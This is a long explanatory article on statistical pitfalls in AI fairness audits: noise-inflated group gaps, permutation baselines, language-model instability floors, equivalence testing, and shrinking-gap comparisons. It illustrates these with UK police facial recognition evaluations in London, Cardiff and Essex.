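| 20 | 11.2 points | 5.6 points | 2.8 points |

Adding groups of the same size increases the gap fairly slowly. But auditors usually add groups by dividing the same people into smaller ones, which increases the gap faster. With 1,000 people in total, the average gap is 1.5 points for two groups, 9 points for ten and 16 points for twenty.

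Noise inflates the measured gap between the highest and lowest error rates because that gap can't be negative. Suppose women and men have the same true error rate, but women's measured rate is 3 points above men's in half of all tests and 3 points below in the other half. The women's rate minus the men's averages zero, but the highest rate minus the lowest is 3 points every time. In general, by Jensen's inequality, the average of absolute values is at least as large as the absolute value of the average. Lum and colleagues use this to prove that the average distance from the mean also comes out too high.

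They checked the other measures by simulation, dividing 5,000 people into 5 to 150 equal-sized groups. Every measure was too high on average, whether or not the groups' true rates differed. The inflation shrinks when the true differences are large compared with the noise. If one group's true rate is 20 points above another's, chance will almost never reverse their order, and overestimates and underestimates of the gap roughly cancel.

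### Subtracting the noise from the variance

The variance has an advantage over the other measures, because a simple formula describes its inflation:

average measured variance = variance of the true rates + average squared standard error

If ten groups of 100 all have a true error rate of 10%, each measured rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points, or 9 when squared, so the variance of the measured rates will average 9 although the true variance is zero. Lum and colleagues therefore propose estimating the average squared standard error and subtracting it from the measured variance. The statistician William Cochran introduced this correction in 1954, and empirical Bayes methods use the same subtraction to set how far to shrink small groups' rates.

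In the skin app, the squared standard error is 31.9 for darker-skinned men and below 2 for each of the other groups, so the average is 8.6. Subtracting this from the measured variance of 9.7 leaves about 1. The standard deviation between groups falls from 3.1 points to 1.0, so most of the apparent inequality could be noise from the group of 40 darker-skinned men.

A corrected estimate still needs a confidence interval, but computing one with the bootstrap adds noise. The original sample already contains chance differences between groups, and drawing new samples from it adds about as much noise again. Correcting each bootstrap sample once removes only one of these two sources of noise, so Lum and colleagues' "double-corrected" estimate subtracts about twice as much. They tested it on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 100 groups of about 50 people. The table shows how often 95% intervals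 contained the true variance.

| True rates | Group sizes | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal | Unequal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

Lum and colleagues then trained a model on records of 48,842 people from a 1994 US census database to predict who earned more than $50,000. They compared the share of high earners the model identified in each of five racial groups and eight age groups. Some groups were tiny, with the oldest making up 0.1% of the test data. Without a correction, the intervals for the variance excluded zero, which suggested definite disparities by race and age, but the intervals included zero after the double correction.

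The correction applies only to the variance, but reports more often give the largest rate minus the smallest. The corrected variance can also come out negative, and the usual remedy of replacing negative values with zero raises the average estimate again.

The correction can fail where the noise is greatest. Lum and colleagues use the textbook standard error, which is zero for any group with no errors and for any group of one person, whose measured rate can only be 0% or 100%. The correction therefore subtracts nothing for these groups. Many combinations of race and age in the census data contain a single person.

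Even a perfectly corrected variance can hide a badly served group. If a system has an error rate of 10% in 39 groups and 30% in one, the standard deviation is about 3 points. It is also about 3 points if half the groups have a rate of 7% and the other half 13%. An auditor should respond differently to these two results, so the variance can't replace the table of error rates by group.

### Shuffling the group labels

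A permutation baseline shows how large a gap chance alone would produce, and it works for almost any summary measure. The auditor keeps each person's result but shuffles the group labels among the people tested. This preserves the group sizes but removes any real connection between group and error. The auditor then calculates the gap between the shuffled groups, repeats the process several thousand times and compares the real gap with the shuffled ones.

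For the skin app, this means assigning 351 errors at random among 4,040 people. The gap between the highest and lowest group error rates averages about 4.4 points across shuffles, and roughly one shuffle in six gives a gap of 7 points or more. The app's 7-point gap could therefore plausibly have arisen by chance. The table of factory values does not apply here because it assumes groups of equal size.

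Simple shuffling can raise too many false alarms when comparing false negative rates. In *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) simulated two groups of 200 people and a classifier that was right 90% of the time for everyone. In one group 80% of people had the condition, and in the other 20% did. At the 0.05 level, simple shuffling raised a false alarm 12% of the time instead of 5%. The two false negative rates come from about 160 people and 40 people, but after shuffling, each group has about 100 people with the condition. The shuffled gaps therefore vary too little, which makes the observed gap look more unusual than it is.

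DiCiccio and colleagues fix this by dividing every gap, real or shuffled, by its own standard error, which brought false alarms down to 4.9%. Another solution is to shuffle labels only among people who have the condition, so that each group keeps its original number of such people. This is easier to explain and works well when the report covers only false negatives.

The average shuffled gap measures the inflation that would occur if all the true rates were equal. The inflation is smaller when the true rates differ. Subtracting the average shuffled gap from the real one to estimate the true gap, which would give 2.6 points for the skin app, would therefore remove too much when the real disparity is large. Printing both numbers side by side avoids this problem.

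### Comparing tables with different groups

Suppose two developers test the same system, which has a true error rate of 10% for everyone. One reports results for five groups of 400 people and should expect a gap of 3.5 points. The other reports 20 groups of 100 and should expect a gap of 11 points. The more detailed report makes the system look three times as unfair, so ranking developers by their largest gap would penalize those who report in more detail. Lum and colleagues warn of the same problem within a single report, where a model can appear less equal across 40 languages than across 15 age groups even when its true performance varies equally across both.

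A larger test can also make a gap look smaller. If a developer tests ten groups of 100 this year and ten groups of 400 next year, the expected gap falls from 9.2 points to 4.6 even if the system doesn't change. The gap also tends to fall if the developer retests only the group that looked worst, because of regression to the mean. The developer can make the comparison between the two tests fairer by repeatedly drawing 100 people from each of the larger groups and averaging the gaps.

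The same problem affects calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match what happens. Among people given a 20% risk of a disease, about 20% should develop it. The usual measure sorts people into bands by predicted risk and averages the absolute difference between predicted and actual rates. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that this measure is higher in smaller groups even when the predictions are equally good. Comparing a majority with a minority on this measure therefore tends to make the predictions look worse for the minority.

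The size of a raw gap is also a poor guide to the strength of the evidence for it. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, simulated 16 medical prediction tasks and compared patients by 15 attributes, such as insurance and income. They ranked the attributes by the number of tasks with a significant gap, and again by average gap. The rank correlation was 0.56, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When they divided each gap by its minimum detectable difference, the correlation rose to 0.78. An auditor who investigates the largest raw gaps first will often be examining the smallest groups.

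### Language models that change their answers

Testing only some people is one source of noise. Language models add a second, since many of them choose words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. This matters for audits that change only a patient's race or sex in a written case and count how often the model's answer changes, because some of those answers would have changed even if the case had stayed the same.

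In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often a language model's decisions change when the same case is repeated. They released FairMedAgent, a program that takes a model through a patient's care in stages, from triage to prescribing and documentation. They wrote 16 fictional cases and ran each one ten times with identical wording. For each case they recorded six yes-or-no actions, such as admitting the patient or prescribing an opioid. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so 16 cases and six actions gave 4,320 comparisons. The main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, made different decisions in 374 of them, or 8.7%.

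This rate, called the instability floor, ranged from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for advising caution, so the model may have interpreted that decision differently from run to run. Most of the disagreement came from a few borderline decisions. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and action.

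An earlier measurement with four cases gave a floor of 13.6%, with a 95% interval from 6.3% to 20.9%, and two of the six actions seemed never to change. The interval for 16 cases was narrower, from 5.6% to 11.7%. But when Bellibatlu and colleagues recalculated the floor from four of the 16 cases, they got 3.9%. Four cases are clearly too few, and they acknowledge that 16 may also be too few. Running the same four cases a thousand times would not have helped, because extra runs reduce the noise from the model's random choices but not from the choice of cases.

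A floor measured on one model is also of little use for another. Across six models, the floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and of the two smallest models of known size, one had the lowest floor and the other the highest. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. Setting it to zero eliminated the disagreement in three of four models run on a local computer, but the answers of a model running on a company's servers still disagreed in 2.3% of comparisons. Taking the majority answer from five runs removed only 39% of the main model's floor.

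None of the earlier audits that Bellibatlu and colleagues compared had reported a floor for each action alongside its flip rate, the share of answers that changed with the patient's description. One came close by rerunning 100 emergency cases five times on nine models and finding no significant difference between the repeats, but overall percentages can stay the same while individual cases change in both directions. Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that a flip rate can't be interpreted without the floor. Their conclusion doesn't overturn audits that compared how often each group received a treatment, because random changes in opposite directions largely cancel out in such comparisons.

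Their own pilot shows how a flip rate can mislead. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes, changed 6 of 24 actions. Repeating the original description changed 5. Without that comparison, the 6 changes would have looked like evidence of bias. Both figures are flawed, however, because one prompt in the original set was worded differently.

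A flip rate close to the floor is not evidence of fairness either. For a yes-or-no action on one case, the expected flip rate between two descriptions is

average of the two floors + (difference in probability)²

Suppose a model prescribes an opioid to a white patient 60% of the time and to an otherwise identical Black patient 50% of the time. Two runs for the white patient disagree 48% of the time, and two runs for the Black patient disagree 50% of the time, so chance alone produces an average disagreement rate of 49%. A run for the white patient and a run for the Black patient disagree 50% of the time, which is only 1 point higher even though the prescribing rates differ by 10 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend also testing the direction of the changes in treatment when the patient's race is changed. If race has no effect, about as many changes should favor white patients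 as Black patients.

Young and Matthews (2026) reported the floor in a much larger audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* They collected 58,080 answers about patients in pain from 17 models in 24 configurations, varying the patient's race and sex. Answers typically changed only 0.5 percentage points more often when the patient's identity changed than when the same question was repeated. By the formula above, an excess of 0.5 percentage points in yes-or-no answers could still hide a typical shift of about 7 percentage points in the probability of treatment, since 0.07² is about 0.005. Their comparisons of direction are stronger evidence. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the false discovery rate across the whole study. Six remained significant after correction within a single configuration, and all six favored Black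 patients.

The floor and the comparison it checks have to treat random variation the same way. Young and Matthews made some comparisons more precise by keeping the same seed, a number that fixes a model's random choices. One model changed its decision about strong opioids in 17.9% of repeats with different seeds. When they changed the patient's identity but kept the same seed, it changed its decision only 5.7% of the time. Checked against the 17.9% floor, changing race or sex would seem to make the model more consistent. When the identity and the seed both changed, the figure was 19.3%, close to the floor.

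Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar mistake in their own draft of *AgentFairBench*. They had given models job, loan and medical cases under six names that suggested different races and genders, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores. This gap was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs of an identical case, which they took as a sign of substantial disparity. But even if the names have no effect, the gap between the highest and lowest of six random scores is on average 2.25 times the gap between two random scores (2.53 standard errors compared with 1.13). The proper baseline is the gap between the highest and lowest scores across six identical runs.

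Their final analysis also used a randomization test to check whether particular names consistently score higher or lower. In four of the hiring tests, it found that names had a small effect, even though the spread between names was no wider than chance would produce. White men's names scored lowest in all four.

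## When "no significant difference" is reported as "no bias"

A non-significant result can mean that two groups' true error rates are equal or that the sample was too small to show that they differ. It is a fallacy to treat "we did not detect a difference" as "there is no difference".

Treating "no significant difference" as "no bias" does the most damage as a rule for approving systems, because developers can improve their chances of approval by testing fewer people. Suppose a system's true error rate is 10% for men and 20% for women, and an auditor approves any system whose error rates do not differ significantly between groups. The system would pass about 71% of tests with 50 people per group, 20% of tests with 200 per group and fewer than 1% of tests with 500 per group.

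### Testing for equivalence

Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test starts by assuming that the gap is large enough to matter and looks for evidence that it is smaller. Before testing the system, the auditor sets an equivalence margin, which is the largest gap they consider too small to matter. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the gap from the test results. If the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, the auditor can call the groups equivalent.

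The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin. If the true gap equals or exceeds the margin, the auditor has at most a 5% chance of declaring equivalence.

Suppose a system makes 20 errors among 200 men (10%) and 24 among 200 women (12%), and the equivalence margin is 5 percentage points. The gap of 2 points has a standard error of 3.1 points and a p-value of 0.52. The 90% interval is 2 ± 1.645 × 3.1, or −3.1 to 7.1 points. Because the interval includes zero and also extends beyond 5 points, the data show neither a difference nor equivalence.

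The table compares this result with three others.

| People per group | Error rates | 90% interval for the gap | Difference | Equivalence within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% and 12% | −3.1 to 7.1 points | Not shown | Not shown |
| 2,000 | 10% and 10.5% | −1.1 to 2.1 points | Not shown | Shown |
| 10,000 | 10% and 11% | 0.3 to 1.7 points | Shown | Shown |
| 1,000 | 10% and 18% | 5.5 to 10.5 points | Shown | Not shown |

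With 10,000 people per group, the gap is statistically significant but too small to matter by the auditor's own standard. A developer with a result like the one in the second row can justifiably claim that the groups' error rates are practically the same.

Showing equivalence takes a lot of people. If both groups have the same true error rate *p*, each needs about

2*p*(1 − *p*) × (1.645 + 1.645)² / margin²

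for 90% power. With a true rate of 10% and a margin of 5 points, that comes to about 780 people per group. If the true rates are 10% and 12%, only 3 points separate the gap from the margin, and each group needs about 1,860. Groups of 200 have almost no chance. Even if the system made exactly 20 errors in each, the interval would run from −4.9 to 4.9 points, barely inside the margin.

The margin should depend on how much harm an error would do. A 5-point gap might be tolerable in an app that sorts holiday photographs, but not in one that screens for cancer. An auditor who picks the margin after seeing the results can always choose one wide enough to call the gap negligible.

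A margin in percentage points is also unsuitable when errors are very rare. If a camera wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 people from one group and 1 in 1,000 from another, the gap is less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the second group faces ten times the risk. For rare errors, an auditor can instead set a margin for the ratio between groups' error rates, or a ceiling on every group's error rate.

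### Seven false matches in London and Cardiff

Police use of face recognition in Britain is an example of judging bias without a margin. In live facial recognition, software compares the faces of people passing a camera in a public place with a watchlist of wanted or missing people. It gives each comparison a similarity score and alerts officers if the score reaches a threshold. Forces have relied on tests by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, to say that their systems treat ethnic groups equally.

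*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested the NEC software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. The laboratory recruited 405 people, mostly through agencies that supply film extras, with some police cadets. They walked past police cameras about 4,000 times in total during five real deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. To produce enough errors to study, the laboratory later replayed the video against 178,000 custody photographs, about 20 times as many as on any watchlist the police had used.

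The study requires outcomes to be "broadly equivalent" across groups but does not set the margin that equivalence requires. Instead, it counts a system as equitable "if the variation in performance between demographic groups is not statistically significant". A system also passes if its performance does not vary between groups, or if the variation would make virtually no difference in practice.

At the software's default threshold of 0.60, 12 walks produced a false alert. They involved seven people.

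| Group | Share of walks | People falsely matched |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 26% | 4 |
| Black | 29% | 3 |
| White | 45% | 0 |
| Aged 21 to 30 | 26% | 7 |
| All other ages | 74% | 0 |

Mansfield found no significant imbalance and concluded that false alerts were equitable by gender, ethnicity and age at this threshold.

If false matches were spread across ethnic groups in proportion to their walks, the chance that none of the seven would be White is 0.55⁷, or about 1.5%. That figure overstates the evidence, because the comparison was chosen after seeing the data. An exact test that compares all three ethnic groups at once avoids this problem and gives a p-value of about 0.02 or 0.04, depending on how it ranks the possible outcomes. This suggests a disparity, but the evidence is not strong, since the study also compared sexes and ages.

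The age pattern is much harder to explain by chance. The probability that all seven people would fall into the same age band, out of four, is about 1 in 4,000. The study gives no p-value for false alerts at 0.60, so readers can't see how it reached its conclusion. It may have compared average rates per person, as it did for recognition. A few people with repeated false alerts can make such averages very noisy.

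Results at lower thresholds also suggest a disparity. At 0.58 the software falsely matched 15 people, of whom 11 were Black, four were Asian and none were White. At 0.56 it falsely matched 33, including 22 Black people and three White people, and Mansfield reports a significant imbalance. Most likely, the disparity was still there at 0.60 but there were too few false matches to show it. The data can't prove this, because the balance between groups could change as the threshold rises.

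There were no false alerts at 0.64, so the system passed automatically. By the rule of three, zero false alerts among 111 Black participants is still compatible with up to 2.7% of Black people being open to a false match under the same test conditions.

The study also counted the software as equitable for Black women. It recognized them on 83% of their walks and everyone else on 90%, with a p-value of 0.051. A p-value of 0.049 would have reversed the finding on almost identical data, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from about zero to 14 points. It would be just as wrong to call the result proof of bias, because Black women had the lowest rate of six groups. If all six had the same true rate, the chance that at least one would stand out this much is roughly one in four.

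Mansfield notes that the study did not correct for multiple tests. This was the cautious choice for a study that treats a non-significant result as a pass, because a correction would have made the system more likely to pass.

### The same people and two other systems

The National Physical Laboratory has since used its recordings and photographs of 401 of these people to test other software. Its report *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers a Cognitec program that searches the Police National Database for faces from crime scenes and other images. At a threshold of 0.8, the program returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The laboratory reported that the differences between ethnic groups, and between Black women and Black men, were statistically significant.

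So a test with about 400 people can find a large disparity if the system makes enough errors. At 0.8 there were roughly 100 false matches in 3,914 searches. At 0.85 there were about eight, and the laboratory judged the variation too small to assess as significant. The rate for Black women was then 1.2%, against 0.4% for Asian men and zero for the other four groups. (The ratio of 5.5% to 0.04% is more than 100, but it means little, because the rate for White people reflects about one false match.)

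The National Physical Laboratory wrote that corrections for multiple comparisons "were not needed". That is fair for the difference between White people and the other two groups, which has a p-value below 0.001. It is less clear for the difference between men and women, which has a p-value of 0.025 and would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the six main comparisons in the same table.

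The Home Office responded that it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to the AI Incident Database. That phrase could describe a fair system or a test too small to detect bias, and readers can't tell which without knowing the number of errors in the test.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the software that Essex Police use, with the same street video and a watchlist of about 180,000 photographs. The table gives false alerts as a share of walks.

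| Threshold | False alerts | Black people | Asian people | White people | Significant variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | About 117 | 6.98% | 3.27% | 0.30% | Yes |
| 45 | 48 | 3.52% | 0.71% | 0.12% | Yes |
| 50 | 21 | 1.71% | 0.20% | 0% | Yes |
| 55 | 7 | 0.54% | 0.10% | 0% | No |
| 60 | 2 | 0.18% | 0% | 0% | No |
| 63 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | None observed |

At a threshold of 40, the false alert rate was 10.24% for Black women and 0.24% for White women. Black people had the highest rate at every threshold that produced any false alerts. The difference is statistically significant at 50 but not at 55, as the number of people with false alerts falls from ten to three. The National Physical Laboratory considers the system equitable at 55 and above.

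The three people who set off false alerts at threshold 55 were a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. The published rates imply that the woman set off five of the seven alerts and the men one each. The laboratory sensibly averaged each person's results before comparing groups, so her five alerts did not count as five independent findings. But that leaves only three people as evidence. Even if false matches were unrelated to ethnicity, there would be about a 17% chance that none of the three was White, so the absence of White people could not have been statistically significant.

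The laboratory reports a standard error of 0.00% for White people, which is what the textbook formula gives when no errors are observed. The system produced no false alerts among 168 White participants, so the Wilson interval for the share of White people it would falsely match under these conditions is 0% to 2.2%. For Black people, with two false alerts among 111 participants, the interval is 0.5% to 6.3%. Newcombe's method gives an interval of −0.8 to 6.3 percentage points for the gap (the Black rate minus the White rate).

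An equivalence test would have needed far more people. If the true share was 0.75% in both groups, close to the overall figure of three in 401, and the margin was 1 percentage point, each group would need about 1,600 people for 90% power.

The laboratory describes correcting for multiple tests as "beyond the scope" of this evaluation. As with the NEC test, a correction could only have helped the system pass. The weakness at threshold 55 was that there were too few false alerts.

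### The Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) states that independent testing shows the tool "performs consistently across different demographic groups". The NEC study does not support such a broad claim. It found significant disparities in false alerts at a low threshold and in recognition by age, and only seven people were falsely matched at the default threshold. Pete Fussey, a criminologist who led an academic review of the force's early trials, has objected that so few false matches cannot show that the tool is unbiased.

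The same problem arises with the ten false alerts from the force's own deployments, eight of which involved Black people. According to the BBC, the force stressed the "very small sample size" and said that any imbalances were "not statistically significant".

Whether that is true depends on how many of the people scanned were Black. The table gives the chance that at least eight of ten false alerts would involve Black people if the system were equally likely to flag anyone.

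| Black people's share of those scanned | Chance of eight or more out of ten |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.008% |
| 30% | 0.16% |
| 40% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 60% | 17% |

An exact two-sided test at the 0.05 level would find the imbalance significant if Black people made up less than about 44% of those scanned. In the 2021 census, about 13.5% of Londoners were Black. The share among people scanned could be much higher, because the police do not send their vans to random places. But it would have to be more than three times the citywide share for the force's statement to hold under this test. The force's announcement of the results does not give the share among people scanned.

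A small sample makes a disparity hard to detect, so a non-significant result is no reassurance when a sample of ten looks this lopsided. The force could estimate the missing share with fairly little effort. Mansfield estimated the size of the crowds by having staff count people in one-minute samples of video, and the police could record apparent ethnicity in the same way. Apparent ethnicity is an imperfect measure, but even a rough estimate would be enough to tell 20% from 50%.

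A significant difference between groups could come partly or wholly from the mix of people on the watchlist rather than from the algorithm, because most false matches are between people of the same ethnicity and sex. A watchlist with many Black men on it would tend to produce more false alerts for Black men in the crowd even if the software handled every group's faces equally well. The burden on the people stopped would be the same whether the watchlist or the algorithm was the cause.

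### Two studies of the Essex system

Essex Police began using the Corsight software in August 2024. In an earlier assessment, the force said it would set the threshold at 0.6 or above to keep false alerts equitable. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from the test of NEC's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Each company's software produces its own scores, so a threshold that suits one system doesn't apply to another.

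The force then commissioned both the laboratory's test of the Corsight software and a study by Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past police vans in Chelmsford. The system recognized about half of those on the watchlist and was significantly more likely to recognize Black participants than others. The lower error rate for Black participants is not an advantage to them because, as Bland told the reporters, a wanted person who walks past the cameras is more likely to be identified if they are Black.

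Essex Police contrast the two studies on their website, noting that Cambridge found this disparity significant and the laboratory did not. But the two results don't necessarily conflict, because tests of different sizes and designs can differ on significance even when the true gap is the same. The estimates are a better guide, and the laboratory's are in the same direction as the Cambridge finding. At threshold 55, the system recognized Black men on 94.3% of walks and White men on 86.5%.

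The laboratory's p-value of 0.15 comes from a test across all six combinations of ethnicity and sex. The gap between Black and White men, the two groups at the extremes, is 7.8 points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 13. Although this comparison singles out the most extreme pair, its p-value is still about 0.04 after a Bonferroni correction for all 15 possible pairs. Part of the gap may have nothing to do with faces, since the National Physical Laboratory notes that more Black participants attended on the day with the best recognition rate.

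The more important disagreement is about false alerts. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, a summary from May 2026, states that neither study found evidence that the algorithm "disproportionately or excessively falsely identifies individuals". But the Cambridge report, as quoted by Wilding and Booth, describes its false alerts as "unlikely to be due to chance alone". Four of the six people misidentified were Black, compared with a quarter of the participants. If ethnicity made no difference, at least four of the six would be Black about 3.8% of the time.

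The two studies together provide more evidence than either does alone. Across both, six of the nine people misidentified were Black. If false alerts were spread among racial groups in proportion to their share of participants in each study, the chance of six or more of the nine being Black would be about 1.3%. This is a rough figure, because the tests took place under different conditions and the calculation was prompted by the results. It is enough to reject the claim that there is no evidence of a disparity, but not to estimate its size.

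The force's accounts of the Cambridge findings also differ. Jennings (2026), in *Equality impact assessment*, credits Cambridge with finding that a threshold of 55 gives equitable performance, but Essex Police says the Cambridge study suggested a threshold below 55.

The studies also found very different overall recognition rates, which neither significance verdict reflects. At threshold 55 the laboratory measured a rate of 89%, while Biometric Update reports 50.7% for Cambridge. A difference that large suggests that the street, the cameras or the photographs mattered a great deal, and they could matter more for some groups than for others. *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), published by the Essex Centre for Data Analytics (ecda), record that in November 2025 an independent ethics committee sensibly told the police not to ignore either study and to ask both teams together why their results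 differed.

Essex Police say they are confident that threshold 55 produces "no evidence of demographic disparity in outcomes". They cite both the laboratory's test and their own deployments. Jennings counts four false alerts in those deployments up to February 2026, which is far too few to compare groups.

### Whether a difference matters in practice

The police have a good case that false alerts are rare. Jennings reports about 2.6 million faces scanned in Essex, or one false alert for every 650,000. (The website gives the total as "more than 108,000 faces" for the same four false alerts, which would be one in 27,000.) Since resuming deployments, the force has scanned another 353,000 faces without a false match, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. By the rule of three, that is compatible with a true rate of up to about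 1 in 118,000. London had 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in 2025, according to a motion in the London Assembly's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026).

The consequences of those alerts have also been limited. The Metropolitan Police say officers did not stop four of the ten people in their 2025 report and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. A search of a police database after a crime can do more harm. Wilding and Booth describe a man police arrested for a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited, after software wrongly matched him with another man of south Asian heritage.

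Raising the threshold reduces false alerts for everyone. In the Corsight test, raising it from 45 to 63 reduced the false alert rate for Black people from 3.5% of walks to zero and closed the observed gap with White people. This benefits the people who had the most false alerts, even if the ratio between the groups' true rates stays the same. However, the system then recognized people on the watchlist on 83% of their walks instead of 94%.

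The National Physical Laboratory also considers whether a disparity is large enough to matter, using College of Policing guidance, which suggests that fewer than 1 in 1,000 people should get a false alert. At threshold 50 with a watchlist of 18,000, the false alert rate for Black women would be about 1 in 370, so the system fails. With a watchlist of 1,800, the rate would be about 1 in 3,700, so the system passes even though the variation between groups is statistically significant.

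A ceiling like this is more useful than a finding of "not significant", but the laboratory applies it only after finding significant variation. At threshold 55 it found none, so the system passed without this check. With a watchlist of 18,000, the estimated rate for Black women at that threshold is about 1 in 1,200, just within the ceiling. The standard error is as large as the estimate, so the true rate could easily be above the ceiling. The test has not shown that the system meets the standard for Black women with a watchlist of that size.

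Essex uses watchlists of about 2,200, and the evidence at that size is much better. The estimated rate for Black women falls to about 1 in 10,000. That estimate rests on one woman out of 60, who set off an alert on half her walks. The Wilson interval for the share of women like her runs up to 9%. Even if the true share were 9% and each of them set off alerts as often as she did, the rate would still be about 1 in 1,800. The force could therefore reasonably make a narrower claim than "equitable", which is that its false alert rate is probably below 1 in 1,000 for every group the laboratory tested.

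A system can meet the ceiling even if one group faces a much higher risk than another. A system with a false alert rate of 1 in 2,000 for Black people and 1 in 50,000 for White people would pass, although Black people would face 25 times the risk. The ceiling also allows many false alerts when cameras scan whole crowds. A force that scans three million faces a year and only just meets the ceiling would produce about 3,000 false alerts.

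## Testing whether a gap has shrunk

Developers often respond to a bad audit by releasing a new version and reporting a smaller gap. Suppose the old version of a system makes errors on 20 of 100 women and 10 of 100 men. The developer then tests the new version on different people, and it makes errors on 15 of 100 women and 9 of 100 men.

| | Women | Men | Gap | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
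| Old version | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 0 to 20 points | 0.046 |
| New version | 15% | 9% | 6 points | −3 to 15 points | 0.19 |
| Reduction | 5 points | 1 point | 4 points | −9 to 17 points | 0.56 |

The last row gives little evidence that the update removed the disparity, although the developer might announce that it did because the gap was significant in the old version and is not significant in the new one. The change in a gap is a difference between two differences, so it contains the noise in all four error rates. The two gaps have standard errors of 5.0 and 4.6 points, so the standard error of the change is √(5.0² + 4.6²), or 6.8 points. With that much uncertainty, the gap may have closed completely or nearly doubled.

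Gelman and Stern (2006) named this mistake in the title of their paper, *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*. If one effect is 25 and another is 10, each with a standard error of 10, only the larger is significant, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14, which is not significant. The same can happen when the p-values are far apart, so the problem is not just that 0.05 is an arbitrary cutoff. Gelman's blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p-values of 0.005 and 0.2, which most readers would take as strong evidence and no evidence. If they came from two identical experiments, the difference between the results would be only about 1.1 times its standard error (p = 0.28).

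Showing that a gap has shrunk takes far more people than detecting the gap itself. If the error rates for both groups in both tests are about equally noisy, detecting that a gap has halved takes eight times as many people per group as detecting the original gap. In the example, an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point gap requires about 200 people per group, but the same chance of detecting its fall to 6 points would require about 2,250 per group in each of the two tests.

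Few tests are large enough to detect a small change in a gap. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests image-interpreting models on 142 faces for each combination of race and gender. With error rates of about 10%, two separate tests of that size would reliably detect only a change of at least 14 percentage points in the gap between two such groups. The models also had gender biases in opposite directions when the photographs were tightly cropped, so a report has to specify which group had the higher error rate. If one version's error rate is 6 points higher for women and the next version's is 4 points higher for men, the gap has shrunk by 2 points, but women's error rate relative to men's has fallen by 10 points.

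### Testing both versions on the same people

An auditor can narrow the interval by running both versions on the same people. If the old version gets a blurred photograph wrong, the new one often will too, so a sample with many blurred photographs raises both error rates and has less effect on the difference between them. In the example, this would mean testing both versions on the same 100 women and 100 men.

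| Result | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in both versions | 13 | 8 |
| Wrong in the old version only | 7 | 2 |
| Wrong in the new version only | 2 | 1 |
| Right in both versions | 78 | 89 |

The error rates are the same as before, but only the 12 people whose results changed show a difference between the versions. If the new version fixes *f* errors in a group of *n* people and introduces *b* new ones, the standard error of the change in that group's error rate is

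√(*f* + *b* − (*f* − *b*)²/*n*) / *n*

This gives 3.0 points for women and 1.7 for men. Combining them as before gives 3.4 points for the change in the gap, half the earlier figure, and an interval of about −3 to 11 points. Even if the new version had introduced no new errors, the interval would run from about −1 to 9 points. Pairing is a great help, but 100 people per group are still too few here. (The formula is also rough when so few results change.)

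A paired analysis needs each person's result from both versions, because many different tables like this one can have the same totals. The developer must save the old version or its outputs, and must test both versions on the same photographs with the same labels and threshold. The developer also needs a rule for faces that one version fails to detect, since dropping them from that version's results breaks the pairing and may remove the hardest cases. If a language model's answers vary from run to run, each version should answer every question several times.

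### Regression to the mean

A group that did worst in one test will usually do better in the next, even if the system stays the same. In the earlier example of ten groups of 100 people, all with a true error rate of 10%, the worst group scores about 14.6% on average through bad luck, while the other nine average 9.5%. On a fresh sample, each group should average 10%. If a developer released an update between the two tests that had no effect on error rates, they could still report that it had closed a 5-point gap.

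When groups' true error rates differ, only part of a group's measured excess over the average disappears on retesting, and the shrinkage formula estimates how much. If the true rates vary by about as much as the standard error of each measured rate, and the average is 10%, a group measured at 16% should have an error rate of about 13% on the next test.

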